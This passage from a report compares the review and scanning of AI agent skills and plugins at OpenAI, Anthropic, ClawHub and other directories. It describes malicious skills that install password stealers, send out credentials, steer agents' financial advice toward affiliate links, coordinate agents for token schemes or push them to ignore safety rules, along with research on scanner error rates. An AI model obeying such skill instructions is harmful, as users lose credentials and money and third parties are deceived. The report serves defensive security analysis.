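The difference over outside instructions is more serious. Suppose the Acme Notes skill told the agent to read the "latest guidance" on Acme's website before every task. The guidance could be harmless when the skill was reviewed, then a month later include an instruction to copy the user's files, without any change to the skill itself. Anthropic bans this arrangement even if the guidance is harmless. OpenAI's guidelines would prohibit the malicious guidance, because a plugin must act only within the task the user has authorised, but they do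 not prohibit the arrangement itself. A related OpenAI rule for servers bars publishers from using a general-purpose tool to fetch and run operations that they did not list individually for review.

OpenAI is stricter about health data. It forbids plugins from collecting or processing protected health information, while Anthropic asks connector publishers whether they handle personal health data and requires care with sensitive data generally.

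OpenAI's ban on trades is hard to reconcile with its own directory. Its guidelines prohibit "Execution of money transfers, crypto transfers, or investment trades" and mention no exception. But its help page gives advice about pending Coinbase trades, which only makes sense if the Coinbase plugin can submit them. OpenAI may have made a special arrangement with Coinbase, but neither page explains it. Anthropic's policy at least states that Anthropic can grant publishers exceptions in writing.

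OpenAI's plugin guidelines do not include the GPT Store's ban on GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. A publisher who packaged a flirtatious persona as a skill would still have to follow OpenAI's general usage policies and make the plugin suitable for a 13-year-old, which ought to exclude most such personas. OpenAI must judge how strictly to apply that standard to a skill with no explicit content, much as it did with the store's girlfriend GPTs. Anthropic's directory policy does not mention teenagers, and its submission instructions do not explain what happens if a publisher answers that a plugin is for under-18s.

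### When a tool changes after approval

OpenAI scans the remote servers of published plugins every day. In an example from its documentation, a publisher adds the tool "create_note", changes "search" to allow searching within a particular folder, and deletes "archive_note". At the next scan, OpenAI removes "archive_note" immediately. If "create_note" passes the automated checks but the new version of "search" does not, users get "create_note" and keep the old definition of "search", without the folder option. OpenAI also holds back additions and changes whose checks are unfinished.

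If Acme thinks OpenAI was wrong to hold the change, it can appeal to the review team, which considers all the held changes from that scan together. Automatic updates to the server's tools pause while the appeal is open. OpenAI says that correcting the tool and scanning again is usually faster.

At Anthropic, Acme would just put all three changes on its server. Anthropic tells publishers that they do not need to resubmit a connector to change its tools. Only the tool names printed on the directory listing need a reviewer's approval. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* added that "there is no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools at its next connection. Anthropic has since removed the sentence about re-review. Its directory policy says that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews", so it may now recheck connectors in some way. However,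 it does not describe anything like OpenAI's daily scan or OpenAI's power to hold back a single tool.

| Change that Acme makes | OpenAI plugin | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool to its server | Users cannot use it until it passes automated checks | Acme deploys it without resubmitting the connector |
| Rewrites a tool's description | The old description stays in use until the new one passes | Acme deploys it without resubmitting the connector |
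| Deletes a tool | The tool leaves the published list at the next scan | Acme deploys the change without resubmitting the connector |
| Changes the server's code but leaves the tool's description alone | Takes effect at once, with no scan needed | Takes effect at once, with no resubmission |
| Edits a skill in the plugin | Acme uploads a new ZIP, which goes through checks and review again | Anthropic scans the new commit; users keep the old version until the new one is published |

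The difference would matter most with a deliberately false label. If Acme added a tool called "delete_note" and marked it as read-only, OpenAI's automated checks would have a fair chance of detecting that the name contradicts the label, and nobody could use the tool in the meantime. At Anthropic, the tool could reach users straight away. Depending on the user's and organisation's settings, Claude can run read-only tools without asking for confirmation, so the false label might remove the only remaining safeguard.

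Neither company has a safeguard against changes to a server's code that leave the tool's description the same. Acme could keep the approved description, input format and labels for "search" but have the server store a copy of every query, and a scan that compares definitions would find nothing new. OpenAI acknowledges this limit when it tells publishers that it retains "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". Server changes also take effect before any scan can discover them. A company that doesn't run the server can't inspect its code, but it could send test requests at random intervals and compare the answers. That would catch a tool that had begun to return different results, but not one that kept copies of queries.

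Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a further check for Enterprise organisations, a scan that runs when someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin. It has been on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. The scan returns a pass, a warning or a failure. After a warning, the user can continue past a caution banner. A failure blocks the package unless someone with the right permission allows that version, and every new version is scanned again. Anthropic cautions that a pass only means the scan found no sign of deliberate misuse, so a badly designed skill could pass and still do damage. The scan does not cover MCP servers or packages that were in the organisation before it was switched on.

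### No public enforcement record

OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions and policies for publishers contain no counts of submissions, rejections, removals or successful appeals. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot judge either company's enforcement record, including how often it applies a strict policy. Outside researchers later supplied some figures for the GPT Store, but they could not see how many GPTs OpenAI had rejected at the start.

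Anthropic gives each connector publisher a health badge, an error rate, a count of the accounts that used its tools, and its rank in the directory. Publishers see only their own organisation's figures, which show whether a connector works but not whether it behaves honestly.

The reported failures are modest. Developers on OpenAI's forum said they could not find out why their apps had been rejected. _millie.on waited about a month for a rejection that gave no reasons (*App rejected after a month with no explanation*). LaunchFast noticed a rejection in the dashboard after about three weeks but had received no email (*App rejected no rejection email / reason*). olivier_millier saw the status of a bicycle comparison app change briefly to "Rejected" and then back to "Review" (*App rejected with no reason shown*).

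The three complaints don't show how common the problem is, since developers whose reviews went smoothly have little reason to post. But they reveal a weakness in the appeal process, because OpenAI tells publishers to appeal by replying to the rejection email, and LaunchFast had no email to reply to. The answer on the forum was to contact OpenAI's support address with a case number.

Outsiders could get part of the missing record from OpenAI's catalogue. Owners and administrators of eligible ChatGPT workspaces can export a list of public plugins with their developers, versions, dates added and verification status, and OpenAI refreshes the data daily. Someone who saved the file every day could count the plugins that disappear and work out how long each had been listed. The file would not show whether OpenAI removed a plugin or the publisher withdrew it, and it would omit plugins that OpenAI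 rejected before publication.

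## ClawHub, an open directory of agent skills

Outsiders know far more about enforcement at ClawHub than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because anyone can download its skills, scan them and publish the results. ClawHub belongs to the OpenClaw project, created by the programmer Peter Steinberger. ClawHub opened with almost no checks and has been adding them since.

### The first rules and ClawHavoc

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. OpenClaw said this rule "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". Even so, OpenSourceMalware found at least 14 malicious skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*.

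Steinberger responded by adding a report button, as The Hacker News (2026) described in early February. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that drew more than three separate reports. This depended on users noticing a problem, which is hard when a skill quietly copies a password. Four people acting together could also hide a harmless skill.

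The security company Koi then examined all 2,857 skills in the directory. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) counted 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. (The bot in the title is an OpenClaw agent called Alex, which helped with the search. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, validated every finding.)

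The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as things people were likely to want. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities, and 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. The listings had instructions to install another program to make the skill work, and that program was malware.

The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, files from the Desktop and Documents folders, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also steals SSH keys, which can give a thief access to the victim's other computers. The Windows malware recorded keystrokes and could capture any credentials the agent held. One of the six skills outside the main campaign, a supposed weather tool, sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address.

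Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. A few days later, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reported on a scan of a historical copy of ClawHub for the security company Snyk. The researchers had confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. Eight were still available on 5 February, and four of the eight have the same names as skills on Koi's list.

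By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824. The new finds included fake security scanners.

### VirusTotal, ClawScan and SkillSpector

ClawHub's first automated check, announced in February, used VirusTotal, the scanning service that GPTracker had used on web addresses. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packed each skill into a ZIP file and computed its hash, a code that changes if any part of the file changes. If VirusTotal already had an AI verdict for that hash, ClawHub used it. Otherwise ClawHub uploaded the whole skill to VirusTotal, and a language model read SKILL.md and the accompanying scripts and summarised what they would do.

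ClawHub approved skills that the scan rated benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also promised to rescan every active skill daily. But the scan ran after publication, so a skill could be public before the result came back. OpenClaw described the scan as "not a silver bullet", since a database of known malware offers little help against a harmful instruction written in ordinary language.

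ClawScan was OpenClaw's attempt to deal with such instructions. Its first version used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to read each skill and look for risks specific to agents, drawing on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

In June OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and mismatches between a skill's purpose and what it does. OpenClaw also changed ClawScan so that the Codex agent received the findings of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's static analysis, which searches files for dangerous patterns without running them. The agent used these findings, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to rate the skill Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. SkillSpector's findings were advisory and could not block a skill by themselves.

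Each published skill also received a Skill Card, in a format designed by NVIDIA, stating who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies these facts itself, which is an improvement on the skill format's own permissions field. Pandey and colleagues found that most skill authors left that field empty and many of the rest filled it in wrongly. However, the publisher named on the card is an account, which may not be traceable to a person. In July OpenClaw still required only a GitHub account "old enough to pass the upload gate".

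Manifold Security found 23 plugins that outsiders had published under names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written Chinese news brief. There was no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, removed the plugins by 19 June, and opened a process for brands to claim their names.

### From upload to verdict

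This section describes ClawHub's process as OpenClaw described it on 25 November 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub first checks that the account may publish under the chosen owner's name, and that the skill's name, version, files and source information are valid. It then stores the release as "pending" and runs security checks on exactly those files. Until the release passes, users can't search for it, install it or download it. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release.

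In June, OpenClaw announced that it would check releases before publication, but in July it told publishers only that new releases "may" stay unavailable until review finished. The firmer rule matters most when a scanner breaks down, because publishers now have to wait, rather than users installing unchecked releases.

The scanners have also changed since June, when the public audit combined SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's own risk analysis. The November version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, in place of VirusTotal. OpenClaw gives no reason there for the change, which is surprising because VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious in the June data. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan and can't block a skill on its own.

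ClawScan mainly tests for coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, requested permissions and contents fit what a user would reasonably expect. A skill for deploying websites can therefore run system commands without looking suspicious. The CSV summariser in Yang and colleagues' example would be more likely to look suspicious, because it sends the table to a third party, which summarising doesn't require.

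Users see an audit status, which guides how they should react, and a risk level, which measures how much power the skill has when used as intended. An audit status of "Pass" means ClawHub found nothing above low risk, "Review" means users should read the findings first, "Warn" means there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill that publishes content, which might get "Review" and "Medium" because it acts through the user's account, even though it works exactly as described.

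Releases marked "Review" or "Warn" can go live, so users have to decide whether to install them. In June, ClawScan rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills (38%) suspicious. Users who see warnings on that many listings will probably stop reading them, and a court might reasonably ask how much users learned from such a warning.

OpenClaw has published ClawScan's code and the configuration that ClawHub uses. According to the July release notes for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a researcher who finds a malicious skill on ClawHub can report the details privately and propose a change to that configuration. The maintainers test accepted proposals against a public benchmark.

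### Holds, appeals and bans

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, as of 25 November, ClawHub can also place a publisher under a moderation hold for severe findings or policy problems. It may then hide the publisher's existing listings, or make new ones start out hidden, until it resolves the matter. It can lift the hold if it confirms that the finding was a false positive.

When a scanner rates a version malicious, the publisher can download the stored scan results, fix the skill, raise the version number and upload it again. These results are much more detailed than the broad category that Anthropic may give after a failed scan.

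A publisher with nothing to fix now has fewer ways to contest a scan result. In May, OpenClaw let owners request a rescan with a single command, and some could appeal from their own view of the listing. The June and November versions of the moderation page contain neither option. They link to an appeal form, but it is for people who cannot sign in or publish because ClawHub has banned or disabled their account.

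ClawHub's rules cover more than malware. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits fraud, covert monitoring, explicit sexual content, impersonation with fake personas, and installation steps that hide what a skill needs to run. It also prohibits abuse of the directory itself, such as publishing hundreds of near-identical listings or inflating download counts. ClawHub may hide or delete a listing, block downloads, restrict publishing, revoke API tokens (keys that let software act for an account) and ban the publisher. It doesn't promise a warning first when the abuse is obvious.

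Between June and November, OpenClaw added a daily check for signs of abuse by publishers. A publisher whose signals reach the threshold for a potential ban can receive an automatic warning. If the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. OpenClaw excludes weaker signals from this process. But it states in its usage rules that a signal "does not prove abuse by itself", and an automatic ban comes close to treating it as proof.

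ClawHub doesn't maintain or repair third-party code, so anyone who finds a vulnerability in a non-malicious skill has to contact its publisher. In *Security*, OpenClaw promises to publicly disclose faults in ClawHub itself when there is evidence that they affected users. One of its examples is malicious content that reached users "because of a platform failure".

### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

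Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. It found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

Three delivered conventional malware. Two of these, published on 17 May, targeted users of the financial charting service TradingView and installed password stealers on Macs. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, more than three months after Koi had described it.

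The third delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that the earlier attackers had also used. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, yet it was still available for download in mid-May. This is the most damaging item in ClawHub's record. Any directory can miss a new attack, but it is much harder to excuse missing one that somebody else has already named in public. (Unit 42 does not say whether JFrog had also contacted ClawHub.)

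The other two skills caused harm without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered comparisons of brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. Each product had an affiliate link, which pays a commission to whoever referred the customer, and the skill required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, which would change agents' recommendations even where the skill was already installed.

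This could work without any password or file leaving the user's computer. Someone who asked which broker to use would get what looked like the agent's own judgement, but the recommendations would come only from a list that earned the publisher money. Affiliate links are common and often harmless when the reader knows about them, but here the user had no reason to suspect one and would struggle afterwards to show what disinterested advice would have been.

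ClawHub's ban on "deceptive financial workflows" is broad enough to cover money-radar, but the examples listed under it include fake invoices, scam outreach and tools that spend money without approval. A reviewer would have to decide that biased advice is also a deceptive financial workflow. Even Anthropic's stricter rule against fetching instructions from outside might not cover money-radar, because it fetched a list of products and kept its instructions in the skill.

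The last skill, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in a wallet that the operator controlled. The operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could then sell to them at a profit. Those buyers might never have heard of ClawHub or agreed to its terms.

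### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | All 2,857 then in the directory | 341 malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 to 5 February | 3,984, from a historical copy | 76 confirmed malicious by hand; 534 with a critical issue |
| Koi | 16 February | Directory of more than 10,700 | 824 malicious |
| Unit 42 | February to May | No total given | 5 harmful and not blocked |
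| OpenClaw | June | Latest public versions of 67,453 | 206 malicious; 25,504 suspicious |

The first two counts are only days apart, but the larger sample produced the smaller number, mainly because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only what they had confirmed by hand. They did not have time to review everything their scanners had flagged, so their 76 is a minimum. The count of 534 skills with a critical issue measures something different, since a scanner can find a serious problem in a skill whose author meant no harm.

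What counts as malicious varies even among the confirmed cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two of their 76 as taking "no malicious action per se", though both skills inserted strange text into everything the agent wrote and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. A count limited to data theft would have excluded them, and probably money-radar too.

None of these figures is a count of attackers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if somebody republished it under another name or account. A single party had created more than 40 skills on the same pattern. Of the 341 skills in Koi's count, 335 belonged to one campaign, so ClawHub may have been dealing with very few people. That would make bans more useful if those people can't easily open new accounts, but nearly useless if they can.

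OpenClaw's count of 206 came later, when the directory was much larger and most of the known ClawHavoc skills had gone. The count also depends on ClawScan's verdict, which *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), OpenClaw's paper on the data, calls "the registry's own automated decision". The count would therefore exclude any harmful skill that ClawScan had wrongly cleared.

ClawHub very likely became safer between February and June, but the fortyfold difference between Koi's 12% in February and OpenClaw's 0.3% in June can't show by how much. OpenClaw publishes its verdicts and refreshes the data weekly, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. It doesn't publish the rest of its enforcement record, such as the number of bans, the outcome of appeals and how long each harmful skill stayed up.

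### Since August 2026

The main skill-malware campaigns reported since August centred on sites other than ClawHub. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered one on skills.sh, a directory owned by the web-hosting company Vercel, where Zenity Labs found cloned skills that stole credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though that figure can count the same user many times. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described another campaign, which had been running since July and still had one copy listed on skills.sh.

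OpenClaw's users may still have been affected. Almost a third of the dangerous skills that Zenity Labs identified used Claude Code or OpenClaw to put malware on the user's computer. However strict OpenClaw makes ClawHub's checks, they don't protect someone who gets a skill from another directory. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it themselves.

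## How well scanners tell malicious skills from harmless ones

Whether anyone scans a skill before users find it depends on where they look. Yang and colleagues, whose November 2026 study compares the scanners themselves, list what five directories run:

| Directory | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | OpenClaw's own static rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G |
| SkillMD | SkillMD's own review tool, Cisco's Skill Scanner, SkillSpector |
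| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

The three scanners on skills.sh run on their makers' servers, so Yang and colleagues could not examine how they work and left them out. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did test Snyk's scanner, without access to its internal workings. It caught 28.7% of 3,944 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 of 4,000 harmless ones.

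### Rules, language models and agents

A rule-based scanner compares a skill's files with a list of suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. This is fast (OpenClaw's rules take about a twentieth of a second per skill) and gives the same result every time. But a rule that flags reading passwords will match both a skill that steals them and an email skill that needs to log in.

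Combined scanners add a language model to the rules. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the model can add a warning or make one more serious, but it can't withdraw a warning the rules raised, so it can add false alarms but not remove any. SkillSpector's model reviews every warning and drops those it can't confirm, which removes some false alarms but also some correct warnings.

In agent-based scanning, an AI agent opens the skill's files, searches them and decides what to read next. A.I.G's agent first gathers context, then compares the code with what SKILL.md describes, and finally reviews its findings. The community tool skill-vetter is a skill on ClawHub with written instructions for a coding agent to follow when inspecting other skills. None of the five directories uses it as a scanner.

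### The test skills

Yang and colleagues tested the four open-source scanners that directories use, plus skill-vetter and a rule-based community tool, skillscan-security. Their test set had 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. (The abstract gives a total of 1,147, but the dataset table adds up to 1,477.) Only 243 of the malicious skills came from real directories. Other researchers had written the remaining 643 for earlier benchmarks.

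The researchers removed duplicates from the real skills, which cut one collection from 703 to 193, then read each remaining skill and sorted it by intent and harm. They confirmed 148 of the 193 as malicious. Of 157 in another collection, they confirmed 95 as malicious, relabelled 34 as benign and excluded the other 28 as merely risky or suspicious. Excluding borderline cases probably made the test easier than scanning a real directory, although including skills that earlier researchers had mistaken for malware made it harder.

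The researchers also had to decide what counted as blocking a skill. For Cisco's scanner, they counted any finding rated high or critical. For SkillSpector, they counted a "do not install" recommendation, which the scanner gives when its combined severity score reaches a threshold. A.I.G gives a safety score out of 100 but no verdict, so they counted a score of 60 or below. A different cut-off would have changed A.I.G's error rates.

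### Error rates

The table shows each scanner with the language model that gave it the highest F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that were correct.

| Scanner | Type | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's static rules | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
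| Cisco's Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 | Combined | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | Rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | Combined | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G with GPT-5.4 | Agent | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Agent | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Cisco's scanner had the highest F1 score of those that directories use, but skill-vetter's was higher. A directory that switched from Cisco's scanner to skill-vetter would miss about two more of every hundred malicious skills but wrongly flag about eleven fewer of every hundred harmless ones. Since nearly all skills are harmless, most directories should want that tradeoff. The result for OpenClaw's rules looks very poor, but they are only one input to ClawScan, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

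A scanner's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-5.4 in place of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter flagged 31% of the benign skills. Verdicts also varied when the model stayed the same. When the researchers ran the scanners three times on one collection of real skills, A.I.G's verdict changed for 64% of the skills, SkillSpector's for 57%, skill-vetter's for 33% and Cisco's for 16%. A scanner could therefore flag an honest publisher's skill one day and clear it the next, even if the publisher hadn't edited it.

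Cost is a poor reason not to scan skills. The researchers estimate that running skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent per skill. At that price, SkillsMP could scan its roughly four million skill files for under $5,000.

### Where the errors come from

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. Just over a third concerned access to credentials, settings or local files. For example, a scanner flagged clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, for sending its API key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but an attacker's input could reach the risky operation in only 1% of those cases. Scanners also flagged ordinary workflow instructions as attempts to manipulate the agent, and sometimes treated a file they couldn't inspect as evidence of malice.

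When rule-based scanners miss a malicious skill, it is usually because they don't detect the harmful part. Scanners that use a language model more often detect it but let the skill through, because they rate the problem as too minor or dismiss it during review. Such failures made up between 64% and 90% of these scanners' misses. A.I.G, for example, detected instructions in a financial-analysis skill for the agent to bias its company valuations, but dismissed them as a compliance issue.

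A directory that keeps its scanner's logs may therefore have a record that its own tool identified the danger. In a negligence case, that record would make it harder for the directory to argue that it could not have known.

Some of these errors are fixable. The researchers added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter and tried it on new skills. In one test with GPT-5.4, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9 out of 150 benign skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 out of 150 malicious ones.

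### Why most flags would be wrong

In the test, where 60% of the skills were malicious, 96% of skill-vetter's flags were right. The malicious share is far smaller in a real directory, so a flag there is less likely to be right.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The researchers collected the skills in January 2026 from SkillsMP and skills.rest, the two directories without scanners. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates, ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake credentials, and reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the malicious skills. The directories later removed or delisted all 157.

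Suppose a directory has 100,000 skills and the same malicious share. About 160 are malicious, and skill-vetter, catching 93.0%, flags 148 of them. It also flags 6.3% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is about 6,290. The share of flags that are right is

148 / (148 + 6,290) = 2.3%.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 500 hours to find the 148 malicious skills. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, because only about one in 8,000 skills that passed would be malicious.

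The same calculation gives under 1% for Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6. Liu and colleagues found a similarly low rate for an earlier, rule-based version of that scanner. At most 1.1% of its flags would have been right, even if it had caught all 157 malicious skills.

Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. In June, OpenClaw itself counted about 0.3% of skills as malicious. If that is roughly right, fewer than one in a hundred of SkillSpector's warnings were about malicious skills. Some of the others may have been fair warnings about carelessly written or powerful skills.

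### How far the 2.3% can be trusted

The calculation depends on the share of skills that are malicious and on two error rates, all of which are uncertain. The next table uses skill-vetter's error rates throughout and varies only the malicious share.

| Basis for the malicious share | Malicious per 100,000 | Caught | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 that Yang and colleagues confirmed | 97 | 90 | 6,294 | 1.4% |
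| The 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed | 160 | 148 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| OpenClaw's count for ClawHub, June 2026 | 305 | 284 | 6,281 | 4.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' 157 plus all suspected misses | 4,152 | 3,861 | 6,038 | 39% |
| Koi's count for ClawHub, early February 2026 | 11,936 | 11,100 | 5,548 | 67% |

The first row uses the relabelling described above, since the 157 skills in that collection are those from Liu and colleagues' survey. The fourth row errs in the other direction. Liu and colleagues call their 157 a lower bound. They reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and classed 93% of that sample as dormant malware that had not activated in the sandbox, and another 2% as attacks they had missed. But nobody had seen the dormant code do anything, and Yang and colleagues later rejected many of the cases that Liu and colleagues were sure of. The true figure is probably well below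 4%.

Reading a random sample of skills won't easily show how many malicious ones a scanner misses. Pandey and colleagues read every file of 140 skills that their own scanner had judged benign and found no missed threat. Statistically, that only rules out a share of malicious skills above about 2.1%, which is 13 times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

The scanners' reported error rates may be even less reliable than the estimates of the share of skills that are malicious. Four studies tested Cisco's scanner, with the results below. Two of them, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), were not cited earlier in this report.

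| Study | Set-up | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | With Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 15% | 67% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default settings | 9% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local version, skills from held-out sources | 97.5% | 1.1% |

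The studies used different models, cut-offs and skills, so they don't contradict each other, but a directory could not pick a row and expect the same results. Skill-vetter's results also changed on a further benchmark, where, with the same model, it missed about 71% of malicious skills and flagged only 1.5% of benign ones. At those rates, about 3% of its flags in the example would be right, almost the same as before, but it would catch only 46 of the 160 malicious skills.

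Testing only on real malware is also a problem, because a few campaigns supply most of it. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 81% came from two accounts. VirusTotal is good at recognising the malware from those campaigns. It caught 88% of these skills but only 22% of the full benchmark, which covers a wider range of attacks. By contrast, the small-model scanner in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did worse on real skills, with an F1 of 0.807 on confirmed malicious skills from real directories, compared with 0.905 and 0.966 on two broader benchmarks.

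*MalSkills* (2026) gives good reason to think that scanners can do much better than 2.3%. It ran its scanner on Wild-Skills-150K, a collection drawn from seven directories. The scanner flagged 620 skills, few enough for people to review, and two of the researchers confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious. If the collection has about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the scanner wrongly flagged only around 0.15% of the harmless ones. However, the people who built the scanner also judged its flags, and nobody read the skills it passed, so its miss rate there is unknown.

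### Reading a skill together with its source

Many skills belong to larger software projects on GitHub, and a command that looks alarming in SKILL.md may make sense to someone who can see the whole project. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They gathered 238,180 unique skills from three directories and GitHub, and first showed how little scanners agree on which skills to flag. Five scanners had each checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

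The researchers then sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with its repository, all involving skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as high risk. They could download 2,887. They used a language model to compare each skill with extracts from the project's documentation and code, and to assess whether the project itself looked suspicious. After this comparison, only 15 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

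That 0.52% is a share of flagged pairings, not of all skills, and it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were safe. The researchers had no set of known malicious repositories to test the method on, so nobody knows how many it would miss. Two reviewers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign. That is encouraging, but if one repository in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about 15% of the time. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend the method for sorting warnings, which costs about a cent per skill. It would not help ClawHub much, because the researchers had to exclude ClawHub's skills, which lacked a linked repository.

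A stranger who claims an abandoned repository's name can also inherit its good reputation. The researchers found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names somebody else could have claimed. They registered the account names themselves to prevent this, and advised the affected directories to distribute skills directly instead of sending users to GitHub.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

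*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem look far larger. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected from SkillsMP and skills.rest in December 2025. The survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills drew on the same two directories a month later and had the same first author, Yi Liu, but the share it confirmed as malicious was about 160 times lower.

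The December survey counted three things as vulnerabilities: code meant to do harm, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that might be dangerous even if unintended. A skill could be counted as vulnerable for not specifying which version of another program it needs, a poor practice that would let a bad update in but is common in ordinary software. Security-testing skills had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

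The survey also reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This is still a count of patterns, including reading passwords or access keys, which many harmless skills do. The researchers did not run the skills to see what they did with these credentials.

Whether a skill is malicious or only vulnerable affects what a directory should do about it. Removing a malicious skill and banning its publisher makes sense, but if a skill is vulnerable, its author would usually fix it if somebody explained the fault. The distinction also affects who can be held responsible. A vulnerable skill's author may be identifiable and may have breached a duty of care, while a password thief has probably published under a throwaway account.

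## The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry stores a short description of each MCP server and directions for finding it. It does not hold the servers' code and has no scanner of its own. The project behind the Model Context Protocol runs the registry, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers. Gooding (2025), in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, explains that the registry was meant to replace a disorganised system in which programs found servers by searching GitHub, reading fixed lists or consulting catalogues that shared no data.

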